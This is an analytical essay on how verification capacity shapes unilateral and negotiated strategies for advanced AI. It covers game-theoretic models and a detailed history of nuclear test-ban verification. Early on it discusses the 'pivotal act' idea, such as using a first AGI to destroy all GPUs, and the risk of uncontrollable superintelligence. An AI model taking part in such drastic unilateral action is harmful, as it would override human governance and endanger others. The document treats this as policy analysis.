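# Verification and the choice between unilateral and cooperative strategies for the transition to advanced AI

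## Why verification bears on acting alone or negotiating

Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. It developed in arms control, where inspectors count missiles, satellites photograph shipyards and seismographs detect distant explosions. Researchers and some officials now want to apply it to artificial intelligence. Several companies are competing to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and the United States and China are competing through them. Many of those involved fear that the contest will end with a system nobody can control, or with one party too powerful for the others to resist.

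A state or company that takes this fear seriously can act unilaterally, using a lead over everyone else to end the danger without their consent. Or it can negotiate, so that many actors reduce the danger together through agreed steps. Negotiation is difficult because few governments will hold back unless their rivals do too, and a promise that nobody can check is poor evidence that rivals are holding back. The choice between the strategies therefore depends largely on verification capacity, meaning what a party can check at a given time, how reliably and quickly it can do so, and how much secret information the checking reveals.

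*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists three purposes for verification: catching violations so that others can respond, deterring parties who expect to be caught, and letting honest parties prove their honesty. Because of the third purpose, the side under inspection often wants the inspection to succeed. Some kinds of verification work only if the inspected side grants access. National technical means, such as satellites and intelligence, work from outside and need no permission. They were enough for the naval agreements of the early twentieth century because no state could hide a battleship under construction.

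### One act or many

The best-known case for acting alone comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with at least human ability across the board) to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that because the chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, five other actors will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If the powerful actors all hold back, they only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software halts worldwide. Building only a weak, harmless system does not help, because somebody else will build a strong one.

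Yudkowsky concludes that whoever builds AGI first must use it for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. Yudkowsky does not advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need. He argues that no weaker act would suffice, because any system strong enough to prevent every other AGI is also dangerous to operate.

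The two years and the five actors are rough guesses. The argument also makes an exception for a worldwide halt, which would remove the deadline but would require some way to detect who has not halted. Yudkowsky later called for such a halt in a March 2023 *TIME* article, quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025). He also called for willingness to bomb a data centre that intelligence had found to be violating the moratorium.

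Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, responded to the pivotal-act argument in 2022. He agreed that humanity needs to change course sharply but objected to having one actor make the whole change. Suppose the safer world has a hardened internet and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act for one institution to impose all this, while a "pivotal process" would reach the same result by having a number of states and companies each design, build and install parts of it in their own jurisdictions.

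Critch gave two main reasons for preferring the process. A laboratory that plans to destroy other people's chips will frighten its rivals, who will then rush to act first. It will also have to hire people willing to break into other companies and across borders, and those people might turn on the laboratory itself. A process can proceed in steps, without changing the whole world at once. Critch argued that trying to coordinate was safer and more practical, but did not predict that humanity would succeed.

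Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions about verification. A process with many actors works only as well as the actors can observe one another, and describing the end state does not explain how they would do so.

Acting alone looks better when the leader is far ahead, since it may finish before anyone can interfere and loses something by letting rivals inspect its work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on arms control and AI, concedes that a leader has no incentive to join a monitoring scheme if its lead is big enough to confer a durable advantage. Fast progress also favors acting alone, because negotiations take years and a rival may need only months to develop advanced AI. So does an advantage for attackers over defenders,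 because one developer outside an agreement can then harm everyone inside it, and binding nine developers out of ten may achieve very little.

Katzke and Futerman counter that if a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the data centres before the project is complete. The leader could try to hide the project, but the energy use, construction and supply chains are hard to conceal. The rival can steal the work and keep pace if its spies can get in, and may prefer force if they cannot. The visibility that makes a treaty enforceable also makes it difficult to race ahead in secret, so a leader who wants to act alone benefits from poor verification capacity.

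### Two games

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what the parties want. Two standard games from game theory represent the main possibilities. In both, each side chooses either to restrain itself or to race. The row player's payoff comes first in each pair.

In a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both:

| Stag hunt | Other side restrains | Other side races |
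|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are Katzke and Futerman's, except that the two cells in which one side races and the other restrains are swapped. As printed, on the usual reading, they would make restraint the best reply even to a rival who races, which would contradict Katzke and Futerman's own description of the game. With the cells swapped, a side does better by restraining if it expects restraint (10 against 2) and by racing if it expects racing (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and only doubt about each other can push the parties into racing.

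In this case, information about the other side can be enough to make restraint the better choice. If q is the probability that the other side restrains itself, the expected value of restraint is 10q and that of racing is 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude more generally that verification can be far from perfect and still support restraint when mutual restraint is much better than a race.

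That lesson depends heavily on one cell of the table. Restraining while the other side races is scored 0, only slightly worse than the 1 for a race between both. If the 0 is changed to −90, to represent permanent subjection to the winner, the confidence required rises from 11 to about 92 percent. Katzke and Futerman keep the two values close because they think a race may well end in war or in an AI that nobody controls, either of which would be as bad as subjection. A government that rates its own chances in the race more highly will assign different values.

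Some company leaders have described preferences like those in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and replied "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two competing firms. They find that firms have such preferences when the risk of disaster is high relative to the profit from continuing. When the risk is low, each firm continues whatever its rival does.

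The second case is a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Race** | 20, 0 | 5, 5 |

Now racing yields more than restraint, both against a restrained rival (20 against 10) and against a racing one (5 against 0). Both sides therefore race and get 5 each, though they would get 10 each if both held back. Proof that the other side is keeping its word doesn't change this, because each side does best by racing while its rival holds back. To support cooperation, the information has to come with a punishment for cheating. In a repeated game the punishment can be the end of cooperation, and *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that the sooner each side can detect and answer a violation, the easier cooperation is to sustain, even between impatient players.

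*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, such as the United States and China, that choose between pausing and racing. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure drawn from surveys of researchers. The game they face depends on the gap in capability between them, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with the value of winning safely. If the catastrophe looks bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If it looks tolerable, both race, especially when they are nearly level and the winner takes everything. Between these cases, they face a trust game. In another set of cases, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees this as its only chance. A large lead can therefore make the leader more willing to pause,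 and the laggard is then the one that needs monitoring.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are moving towards the region of mutual restraint because the perceived danger is rising. Their evidence is mostly open letters, expert surveys and opinion polls, which show what researchers and the public fear but are weak evidence of the payoffs that officials in Washington or Beijing would assign to each outcome. A party that cannot tell which game its rival is playing would be prudent to design for the prisoner's dilemma.

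### How likely detection must be

Suppose, then, that cheating pays. Let compliance count as zero. Cheating that nobody notices gains G. Cheating that the other side detects costs C, through lost cooperation, sanctions or something worse. The chance of detection is p. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − p) × G − p × C

and a party complies when this is less than zero, which rearranges to

p > G / (G + C).

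As an illustration, suppose C = 5 and G = 10, which fits the second table. An undetected cheat raises the party's payoff from 10 to 20, while a detected one lowers it to 5 because the rival starts racing too. The party complies if p is above 10/15, or 0.67, so an inspectorate that catches three in four violations would be enough. If the prize grows so that G = 95 and C stays the same, the threshold rises to 95/100, and the same inspectorate falls well short. At G = 995, it would have to catch more than 199 in 200 violations. In the stag hunt, by contrast, G is negative because a lone racer ends up worse off than under mutual restraint. The condition then holds at any p, and verification serves only to reassure the parties.

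Real inspections also raise false alarms, which the formula leaves out. If a compliant party faces a chance f of wrongly incurring the penalty C, complying is worth less and the threshold rises to (G + fC)/(G + C). With G = 10, C = 5 and a false-alarm rate of one in ten, it rises from 0.67 to 0.70. The effect is small here but grows with the penalty, which is one reason not to make penalties severe and automatic.

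No verification regime catches every violation. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, testified in 1988 on a new missile treaty with the Soviet Union that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". So for any fixed penalty and any imperfect check, a large enough gain makes cheating worthwhile. Heavier penalties can compensate up to a point. With a 90 percent chance of detection, raising the penalty C from 5 to about 10.6 is enough to deter a party tempted by G = 95. But a decisive military advantage both raises G and lowers C, because a state that has one does not have to accept sanctions from anybody. As C falls towards zero, the required probability of detection p goes to 1. Penalties for seizing such an advantage therefore have to take effect before the violator has it.

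### How soon detection must come

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to turn a violation into an advantage that others cannot reverse. The deterrence condition assumes that the injured side can still do something once it knows, and this is true only if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Suppose inspectors need two months to notice a hidden training run, and governments need three more to agree on a response and carry it out. The agreement then has seven months to spare if the breakout time is a year, but it fails if the breakout time is four months, even if the inspectors are certain to notice the run. Daley makes this point about AI models in particular. Because a violator can copy a model at will, a regime that finds a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning.

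In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how a delay in seeing a rival's progress affects a pact between two firms to slow development. Each firm chooses a development speed between zero and a maximum of one. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below the maximum. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Under the pact, each firm advances at speed g, but it sees its rival's internal progress only after a lag of length L. A firm that breaks the pact and develops at full speed throughout the lag gains a lead of L × (1 − g). It keeps that lead because its rival can start racing too but can't go any faster. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, the firm that cheats ends up three months of full-speed work ahead.

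How this lead affects the pact depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, the firms prefer to race, so the slowdown fails however short the lag is. If the risk is high enough, the slowdown survives any lag, because each firm will keep to the safe speed whatever its rival does. At intermediate risk, the slowdown holds only while the lag stays below a critical length. Placing an outside evaluator inside each firm shortens the lag, so a pact can last under a wider range of conditions. The firms in this model compete for profits indefinitely, and neither wins outright. If a firm could win a prize that ended the contest, the pact would presumably survive only shorter lags.

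Not every increase in detection speed helps, however. In *Racing to Ruin* the same economists assume that a firm's decision to stop is irreversible and that its rival learns of it after a random delay. When detection is slow, a firm that stops cannot count on the other to follow in time, so both can keep racing to disaster even though they would rather have stopped. This result supports better monitoring. But Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first eliminate the outcome in which both stop early, because each firm now loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first. That outcome becomes possible again only when detection is faster still.

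### How much a party can afford to reveal

Giving inspectors more access seems to help meet both conditions. If they can go anywhere at any hour, p rises and detection time falls. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom allow such access.

Their model has a state that might arm and a state that might monitor it. The monitoring state can accept the arming, respond at some loss to itself (by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces), or offer better terms in exchange for a promise not to arm. The other state decides whether to allow inspections. Inspections make violations more likely to be detected. They may also have a disclosure cost, which is the exposure of secrets that improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons, for example, also learn what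 the base does hold and how to attack it.

A deal then has to satisfy two limits on access. The floor is the least access that would make the inspected state expect detection if it cheated. The ceiling is the most access the monitoring state could have and still prefer keeping the deal to exploiting what it has learned. If national technical means already reach the floor, the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspections. If they do not, but the floor is below the ceiling, an open deal with inspections is possible. If the floor is above the ceiling, no level of access allows a deal, even though both states would be better off with one.

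The earlier numbers show how a larger prize closes the gap. Suppose three levels of access give these chances of detection, again for illustration only and with C = 5:

| Access | Chance of detection | Enough when G = 10 (above 0.67) | Enough when G = 95 (above 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence only | 0.40 | No | No |
| Visits to declared sites | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| Any site at any time | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |

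If the inspected state can tolerate visits only to declared sites, the parties can settle when G = 10 but not when G = 95.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that when inspection reveals nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The inspected state can open up until detection is almost certain, and it loses nothing by doing so. This is consistent with the deterrence condition, whose threshold approaches 1 as the prize grows but never reaches it while C is above zero. A huge prize therefore defeats a deal only when something holds p down, which for Coe and Vaynman is usually the military harm that disclosure would do to the inspected state. They add that a slow response need not matter either, because the monitoring state would have been just as slow without a deal. That holds as long as the deal does not weaken the monitoring state's ability to respond.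 A laboratory that has paused, moved its staff and rented out its chips will take longer to respond to a violation than one that never stopped.

The historical evidence comes from three settings. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The great powers' most successful agreement in that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements dealt with arms that each superpower could monitor from outside the other's territory. In 1963, Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year to police a ban on underground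 nuclear tests, but Moscow would accept no more than three.

These rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races Coe and Vaynman picked, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. But the Iraqi case is hard to explain without the trade-off. Iraq had no forbidden weapons, yet it concealed this and was invaded as a result.

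How steep the trade-off is depends on what inspectors have to examine. Small items that a state can make quickly at many sites, or that look like civilian goods, call for more intrusive searches. Each search also does more harm to a state's security if the site holds other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think both problems would be milder for a project to build superintelligence, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because states can keep those data centres apart from their military computing. They admit that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI). *Verification for International AI Governance* treats distributed training as workable with little loss of efficiency and plans for rapid progress in algorithms. Under these more cautious assumptions,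 large visible data centres are a less dependable sign of such a project.

Daley is more doubtful still. The same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so a monitor confirming the size of one training run may also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are. Better analysis, including analysis by AI, catches more violations but also extracts more secrets from the same records. Expecting this, the inspected side hands over less, which makes the monitoring side less sure and leads it to ask for more. Improved technology can therefore raise the minimum level of verification achievable while lowering the maximum. Avoiding this would require a way to check compliance that reveals very little else.

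### Impossible, partial and late verification

The conditions precisely define three ways verification can fall short. Each applies to a particular commitment at a particular date, because satellites may be able to detect only some of the activities that a treaty limits.

Verification is impossible when no access that the parties would accept gives a useful chance of telling a violation from compliance. The cause may be technical, if the forbidden activity leaves no trace or looks just like a lawful one. Or adequate methods may exist but reveal more than any state would accept. A party to an agreement that cannot be verified has to rely on its reading of the other side's interests. This may be enough in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same.

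Verification is partial when the access that the parties will accept gives a real chance of detecting violations, but that chance, p, is below the threshold G/(G + C) for some or all of the activities the agreement limits. Here G is the gain from an undetected violation and C is the loss from being caught. Partial verification can be enough in a stag hunt, where modest reassurance can persuade each side to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, it deters only violations whose gains are small enough given p and C.

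Verification is too late when the chance of detection is high enough but detection and response together take at least as long as breakout, measured from the start of the violation. If the inspectorate does not yet exist, detection time includes the time needed to build it. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that building a robust system would take a few years if the main states are serious about it.

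All three depend on the stakes as much as on the instruments. Inspectors who catch 75 percent of violations soon enough to act on them provide sufficient verification when G = 10 and C = 5. If a technical advance raises G to 95, the same inspections provide only partial verification. If the advance also cuts the breakout time from a year to four months, verification may become late as well.

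## The nuclear test ban

Moscow and Washington both said they wanted to stop all nuclear testing. But in 1963, after five years of argument about how to tell a bomb from an earthquake, they could not agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. That summer they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which Moscow and Washington could each detect without entering the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests, which neither could yet reliably identify. A treaty that bans those too followed in 1996 but is still not in force.

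The limits of verification instruments explain the delay in agreeing to a ban fairly well for the early years. From about 1970, a better explanation is that governments that wanted to keep testing found doubts about verification a convenient reason to refuse a ban.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Radioactive fallout created the demand for a ban. Tests in the open were easy to detect from far away because they gave off debris, sound and radio waves. But in September 1957 the United States contained a small nuclear test, called RAINIER, entirely under the Nevada desert. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT, and the only sign of it at a distance was a faint shaking of the ground.

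The following summer American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how well seismographs could police a ban. RAINIER was the only underground nuclear explosion they had data on. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the one method the scientists accepted, which relied on the P-wave, the first wave to arrive from any disturbance. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so at every station the ground should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing some of its surroundings and pulling others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. One clear downward movement would therefore rule out a bomb. But background noise often hid the first movement, and about ten earthquakes a day produced waves as large as RAINIER's.

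American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 control posts, which the Soviet delegation would not accept. The conference compromised on a British plan for about 170, which would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. The Soviets estimated that this would leave 20 events a year for inspectors to investigate, while the Americans estimated 100.

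In January 1959 the Americans reported that new Nevada tests made the problem look much harder, because the same network would reach 90 percent only from about 20 kilotons up. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both what a network could detect and how strong a signal an explosion would produce.

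Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity, which would reduce the shaking of the ground by a factor of up to 300. A government panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. The Soviet delegates accepted the theory but asked why a country that wanted a treaty would pay people to find ways to evade it. Digging such a cavity also turned out to be difficult. The United States budgeted $3.2 million for one that would hold a 100-ton explosion, and by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction.

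Barth (1998), in *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations*, notes that the scientists split along national lines over what the instruments could do and how to interpret the data. Politics therefore influenced the seismology from the start, but so few explosions had been recorded that honest experts could also differ widely.

### Three inspections or seven

Inspectors could settle whether an ambiguous seismic signal came from an explosion by visiting the site and looking for drilling, subsided ground or radioactive gas, but they first had to find the right place. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device 350 metres underground in New Mexico. The depth estimated from the seismic signals was about 130 kilometres, so the explosion would have been taken for an earthquake. The estimated location was also so far off that the real site lay outside the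 200 square kilometres that Soviet negotiators had proposed to open to inspectors.

Inspectors would see more than evidence of nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might come from near "a highly sensitive defense installation" and offered safeguards against spying during the inspectors' journey. This did not reassure Khrushchev, who later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, quote that remark and show that the Soviet suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". This illustrates Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because Washington hoped to learn some of what Moscow feared to disclose.

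Meanwhile, the three powers had stopped testing in the autumn of 1958, relying only on one another's word. The pause lasted nearly three years, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes it as a success that ended in failure. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began its most extensive test series yet, and it had clearly been preparing for some time. An American panel concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the pause. The US government had not even let its laboratories buy cable, in case this looked like a plan to resume testing. The laboratories carried out a small underground test within two weeks, but no atmospheric test until April 1962. Better seismographs would have given no warning, because preparing for a test produces no seismic signal.

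By 1962 the United States was asking for 12 to 20 inspections a year. Its negotiator, Dean (1963), explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that this allowed one inspection for every five unidentified events. That meant 12 inspections if there were about 60 such events a year, as Soviet scientists said, and 20 if there were 100. Late in 1962 Dean came down to between eight and ten. New research had cut the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes, and in February 1963 William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, expected only 40 or 50 unidentified events a year, which also gives eight to ten inspections at one for every five. But Foster thought intelligence could explain as many as half of those events, as John McCone, the CIA's director, recorded in *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Four or five inspections would then have been enough under the same rule. Foster personally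 thought six would do, and Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider five.

The Soviet Union offered three inspections in 1960. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 it again offered two or three, believing that Dean had already hinted at a number that low. Dean denied having done so. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16* records that when the Americans halved their own figure, a Soviet negotiator took this as evidence that the old figure had no basis.

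Daley describes both numbers as political judgments. This is fair, since no seismograph could show that one event in five was the right share to inspect. The difference still mattered. Suppose that 25 suspicious events remain each year, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that they always recognise a test site when they reach one:

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
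|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 50% |
| 7 | 28% | 84% |

Seven inspections would have seriously deterred a programme of tests, and three would have had about an even chance of working. Neither number would have deterred a state that needed only one explosion. Foster's staff similarly concluded that the Soviet Union might get away with one small test or a few, but not with a meaningful series.

The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections and leave the details for later. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wanted to agree first on how inspections would work, as they explained in a joint letter sent to Moscow in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They suggested pooling the quota over several years, but this did not break the deadlock.

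The remaining option was to ban only the tests that could be detected without inspectors. Eisenhower had proposed a treaty on "policeable" tests in 1959, and Khrushchev had refused because the Americans would go on testing underground. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev accepted such a treaty. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks. Its five short articles do not mention verification, because both sides assumed that national technical means would be enough.

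### Underground testing and the Vela programme

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on conditions that included staying ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union cheated, a sensible precaution after 1961, and running an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The parties had banned the tests they could verify and moved their programmes underground, where verification was hardest. Fallout dropped sharply, and even France and China, which had refused to sign, eventually gave up atmospheric testing. But Richards and Zavales find no sign that the treaty held back the superpowers' weapons development.

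The failure in Geneva did, however, lead the US government to spend far more on seismology. Before 1960 the field received about $700,000 a year in federal support. A government panel recommended spending some $18 million a year, and the government did so, largely through a research programme called Vela. Vela included a worldwide network of standard seismographs, with about 115 stations at its peak, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*.

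With these records seismologists developed a much better way to tell explosions from earthquakes than first motion. An explosion and an earthquake can send equally strong waves through the deep Earth, but the earthquake usually sends far stronger waves along the surface. Seismologists measure the deep waves on a logarithmic scale called mb and the surface waves on another called Ms. An American underground test in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. In Nevada the average gap was smaller, at 0.8 units, so the earthquakes' surface waves were still more than six times larger (10 to the power 0.8 is about 6.3).

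Seismologists could recognise 90 percent of events of body-wave magnitude (mb) 4.5 and above as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out to sea to be bombs. They could identify the rest by comparing surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with mb. By later formulas, mb 4.5 corresponds to an explosion of about five kilotons in Nevada and little more than one kiloton at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

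The first of these results appeared in 1963, too late to affect the negotiations. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though the control posts planned at Geneva were never built. After that, it is harder to attribute the lack of a ban to inadequate monitoring instruments.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised this to 150 after the Secretary of Defense insisted on it overnight. The choice had little to do with verification, since seismographs outside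 the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave the United States time to test the larger warheads it wanted for its next missiles. The United States assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same.

Checking a threshold is a different problem from checking a ban. Nobody doubted that a 150-kiloton explosion was nuclear, but it was harder to say whether it was 150 kilotons or 200. Seismologists estimate the yield Y (in kilotons) from the magnitude m with a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

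m = A + B log Y

The constants A and B vary by location because the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much more of the waves' energy than the rock beneath Kazakhstan. The US government kept its own constants secret, but Richards and Zavales cite published ones: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada, and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for the main Soviet site. A legal Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would register as magnitude 6.08, which the Nevada formula converts to about 470 kilotons. An analyst who corrected for half the difference between the sites would still get about 265 kilotons.

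In 1977 the scientific panel of the Air Force's monitoring centre wanted to be sure of never underestimating the size of a Soviet test, so it chose a correction to its estimates about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. A congressional study found in 1988 that, with the best correction, every Soviet test fell within the scatter expected from a country obeying the limit. Caution about missing a violation is reasonable, but here it produced false alarms, which officials then cited as a reason not to ratify the treaty.

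Officials also overstated how much the uncertainty would help a cheater. Seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might actually have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and was just as likely to be measured at more than 600. Combining several independent methods would also have narrowed the range. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of K, together they are accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.5.

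More methods could be used only with stations inside the Soviet Union, and by the 1980s Moscow was willing to allow them. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up three stations around the Kazakh test site. Members of Congress proposed 12 official stations in 1987. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

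The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and calculate the yield from the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable. The method works only at an announced test, so it could help to police a yield threshold but could not catch a secret test under a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a Pentagon post in charge of nuclear arms control policy, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX could not be spent on a ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and had a side in this dispute, but Gaffney opposed a ban himself and was describing the tactics of other opponents.

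In 1988 the two governments tried the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists attended an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists attended a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. A White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) called CORRTEX effective and nonintrusive. But CORRTEX reportedly measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been an American violation, while distant Soviet seismographs measured it at 140. American officials said the test had been under the limit, and both CORRTEX readings were consistent with that claim, given the method's stated error of 30 percent.

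The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with getting the treaty ratified. A new protocol added on-site measurement and exchanges of test data to national technical means, and ratification followed on 11 December 1990. By then the United States had carried out about 220 tests under the unratified limit and the Soviet Union about 278. Well-calibrated seismographs could probably have verified the limit years earlier. But the experiment used a method that sceptics in Washington had chosen, and it let American scientists be seen taking measurements at a Soviet test site, which Khrushchev would never have allowed.

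### The treaty of 1996

The main testing powers largely stopped testing before they had a comprehensive treaty to verify, and stopping did not depend on a new instrument. The last Soviet test was in October 1990, by which time protests had already forced Moscow to start winding down its test site in Kazakhstan. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium that President Bush had tried to prevent.

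Negotiators began work on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva in 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996. It bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its monitoring system succeeds the one that scientists planned in 1958. A 1994 seismic design needed only about 20 arrays of instruments and 30 single stations to detect events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 across much of Eurasia and North America. The full system, most of which already operates, also has sensors for sound in the oceans and the air, and for radioactive particles and gases. On-site inspections, which Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on, can begin only when the treaty enters into force.

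The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is nearly universal. Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, counted 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, and Tonga has since ratified. Only North Korea is known to have conducted nuclear tests since 1998, most recently in 2017.

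That restraint now looks less secure. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The monitoring system is also short of money (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*).

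### How much the instruments mattered

Better seismographs might not have produced a full ban even in 1963, when the technical doubts were most serious. Richards and Zavales think Congress would have blocked one even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on a number of inspections. The Joint Chiefs argued in April 1963 that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. No number of inspections could have resolved that objection, because it applies equally to a ban that everybody obeys.

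Vela's lower earthquake counts narrowed the dispute by helping to bring the American demand down from 20 inspections to seven. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Dean said on landing in Geneva in July 1962 that control posts inside the Soviet Union might be unnecessary, and Washington corrected him the same day. The Soviet figure barely moved because it reflected what Moscow was afraid to show, which no discovery about earthquakes could change. Research could therefore help only by reducing the access that Washington needed.

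In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were both willing to ban underground nuclear tests above magnitude 4.75, about ten kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 in Kazakhstan, but they disagreed about inspections and about what to do with smaller tests. Later in the 1960s, seismographs outside the Soviet Union, with some extra stations to cover Eurasia, could have verified compliance with that limit, though not with a full ban. Yet the two governments did not return to it, and the limit they set in 1974 was many times higher. This is stronger evidence that they were unwilling to accept a strict limit than anything that happened in 1963.

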